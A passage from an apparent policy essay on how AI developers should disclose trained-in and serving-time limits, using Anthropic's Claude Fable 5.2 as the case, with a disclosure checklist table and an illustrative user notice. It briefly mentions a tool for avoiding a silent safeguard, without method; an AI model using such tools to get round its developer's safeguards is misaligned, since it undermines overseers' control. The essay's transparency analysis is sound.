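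The evidence from November is also anecdotal. It includes Astropulse's decision to stop using Claude and Schirano's tool for avoiding it. Even complete sales figures would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor and with output up to 30% faster, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Sales could rise for those reasons even if AI researchers were leaving. Anthropic could check for this by comparing how much kernel work and ordinary coding the same customers sent before and after the accusations.

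### People who read the card for everyone else

Hardly anyone who uses Claude will read a 319-page card, but they can still benefit if someone else does. Similarly, most shareholders never read a company's accounts and rely on analysts and journalists to notice problems. In June, Jonathon Ready highlighted the paragraph on the silent safeguard, Willison shared a long excerpt with a wider audience, and news outlets then covered it. Because of this attention, even an engineer who had never opened the card ended up with a visible notice.

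A card can discipline the developer even if nobody outside the industry reads it, as long as the developer expects a few competent readers who are willing to criticize it. Mowshowitz reviewed the Fable 5.2 card two days after the release. He agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biological threats and misalignment but objected to its decision on automated AI research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". People who can't judge the technical argument can still see that he doesn't approve everything.

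The arrangement has gaps because volunteers read what interests them. The limit disclosed in the June card applied to AI development, and AI developers are the people most likely to read system cards. A limit that affected nurses or court interpreters might have gone unnoticed for months. Mowshowitz writes that he now focuses on what is new in each card. That is sensible given how many he reviews, but a limit that stays the same from one model to the next could go unmentioned. Secondhand readers can also be wrong, as EconoTimes was.

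### Where to state a limit

A limit that could change someone's choice of model belongs in the launch post, because buyers and reporters read it and can act on it before anyone pays. For example, KIberblick warns that anyone who expects better kernels from Fable 5.2 than from Opus 5.5 is paying the higher price for nothing.

The system card should contain the evidence, such as test scores, known side effects and the version the developer tested. If a limit appears only there, it may technically be public, but customers have to rely on someone else to find it.

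A notice in the product reaches the person whose work is affected, even if they have never heard of either document. The developer can send it automatically when a safeguard acts on a particular request. For example, Anthropic's API returns the category "frontier_llm" when it refuses a request that might help build a competing model. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category. An app built on Claude should explain this in plain words, since most people won't know what the label means.

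A trained-in limit doesn't trigger a notice, so the developer has to post a permanent one where users will see it. The menu where they choose a model would be a good place. The developer also has less reason to keep a trained-in limit secret than a classifier, because knowing that a model is mediocre at kernels doesn't make the model any better at them.

### A checklist for developers

Elie Bakouch, a machine-learning researcher, has asked AI companies to disclose the limits they set in training as well as those they apply at serving time. The request is reasonable because a user gets the same mediocre kernel either way. A company that disclosed only its serving-time safeguards could truthfully say that it never alters answers, while not disclosing that it had limited a skill during training months earlier.

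The table lists seven questions that a useful disclosure would answer. Anthropic's disclosures about Fable 5.2 answer several of them fairly well. The middle column combines the launch post with what Arbus added later, as KIberblick and Pearl report them.

| Question | Fable 5.2 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer limit? | Skills that most directly speed up AI development, such as optimizing kernels and improving language model designs | A complete list, with examples of borderline work |
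| By what means? | Training, with no change to these skills at serving time, plus a visible fallback to Opus 5 on a few topics | Both methods described together in every public statement |
| By how much? | To about the level of Opus 5.5 | Scores for both models on tasks that outsiders can rerun |
| For whom? | Everyone who uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Whether Anthropic's own staff use a version without the limit |
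| How will the user know? | From the launch post, or from a notice when a fallback occurs | A standing notice where users choose the model |
| How can the user appeal? | By sending Anthropic the session ID, which Claude Code displays with the "/status" command | A permanent form, a deadline for replies and published results |
| What has changed since? | Arbus posted clarifications on X | A dated log beside the original disclosure |

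The most valuable addition would be the scores. "About the level of Opus 5.5" is a commitment that outsiders could test, unlike most stated limitations, but they would have to guess which tasks Anthropic meant. If Anthropic published even 100 of those tasks, a developer with a bad result could check whether the limit was a plausible cause before accusing anyone.

The appeal process also needs improvement. Arbus's request for session IDs helped people who happened to see it, but KIberblick noted on November 28 that Anthropic had not yet made an official statement. Customers shouldn't have to follow an employee on X to find out how to report a problem. An appeal also can't remove a limit that is in the model's weights, so the company should make clear that in such cases it can only investigate the result or suggest another model.

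### A sample notice

The following notice is an illustration. Anthropic did not write it, and X and Y stand for scores the company would have to supply.

> During training, we limited Claude Fable 5.2's ability to optimize code for AI chips and improve the design of language models. The limit applies to every user, and you won't see a message when it affects an answer. Results on this work should be about as good as those from Claude Opus 5.5. On our public set of 100 kernel tasks, Fable 5.2 passed X and Opus 5.5 passed Y. We did not limit ordinary coding, traditional machine-learning research or interpretability research. Separately, requests on a few topics, including kernels for some unusual chips, go to Claude Opus 5, and you will see a notice when this happens. If your results are much worse than this, you can send us your session ID and we can investigate, but we can't switch off a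 limit made in training. We published this notice on November 9, 2026, and have not changed it since.

The model menu could disclose the limit in one sentence with a link: "About as good as Opus 5.5 at AI chip code and language model design, because we limited these skills in training." If Anthropic later loosened the limit or found that it also made the model worse at physics code, it should add the change and its date to the notice and keep the old wording visible below, so that anyone who finds a screenshot of the notice can check whether it is still true.
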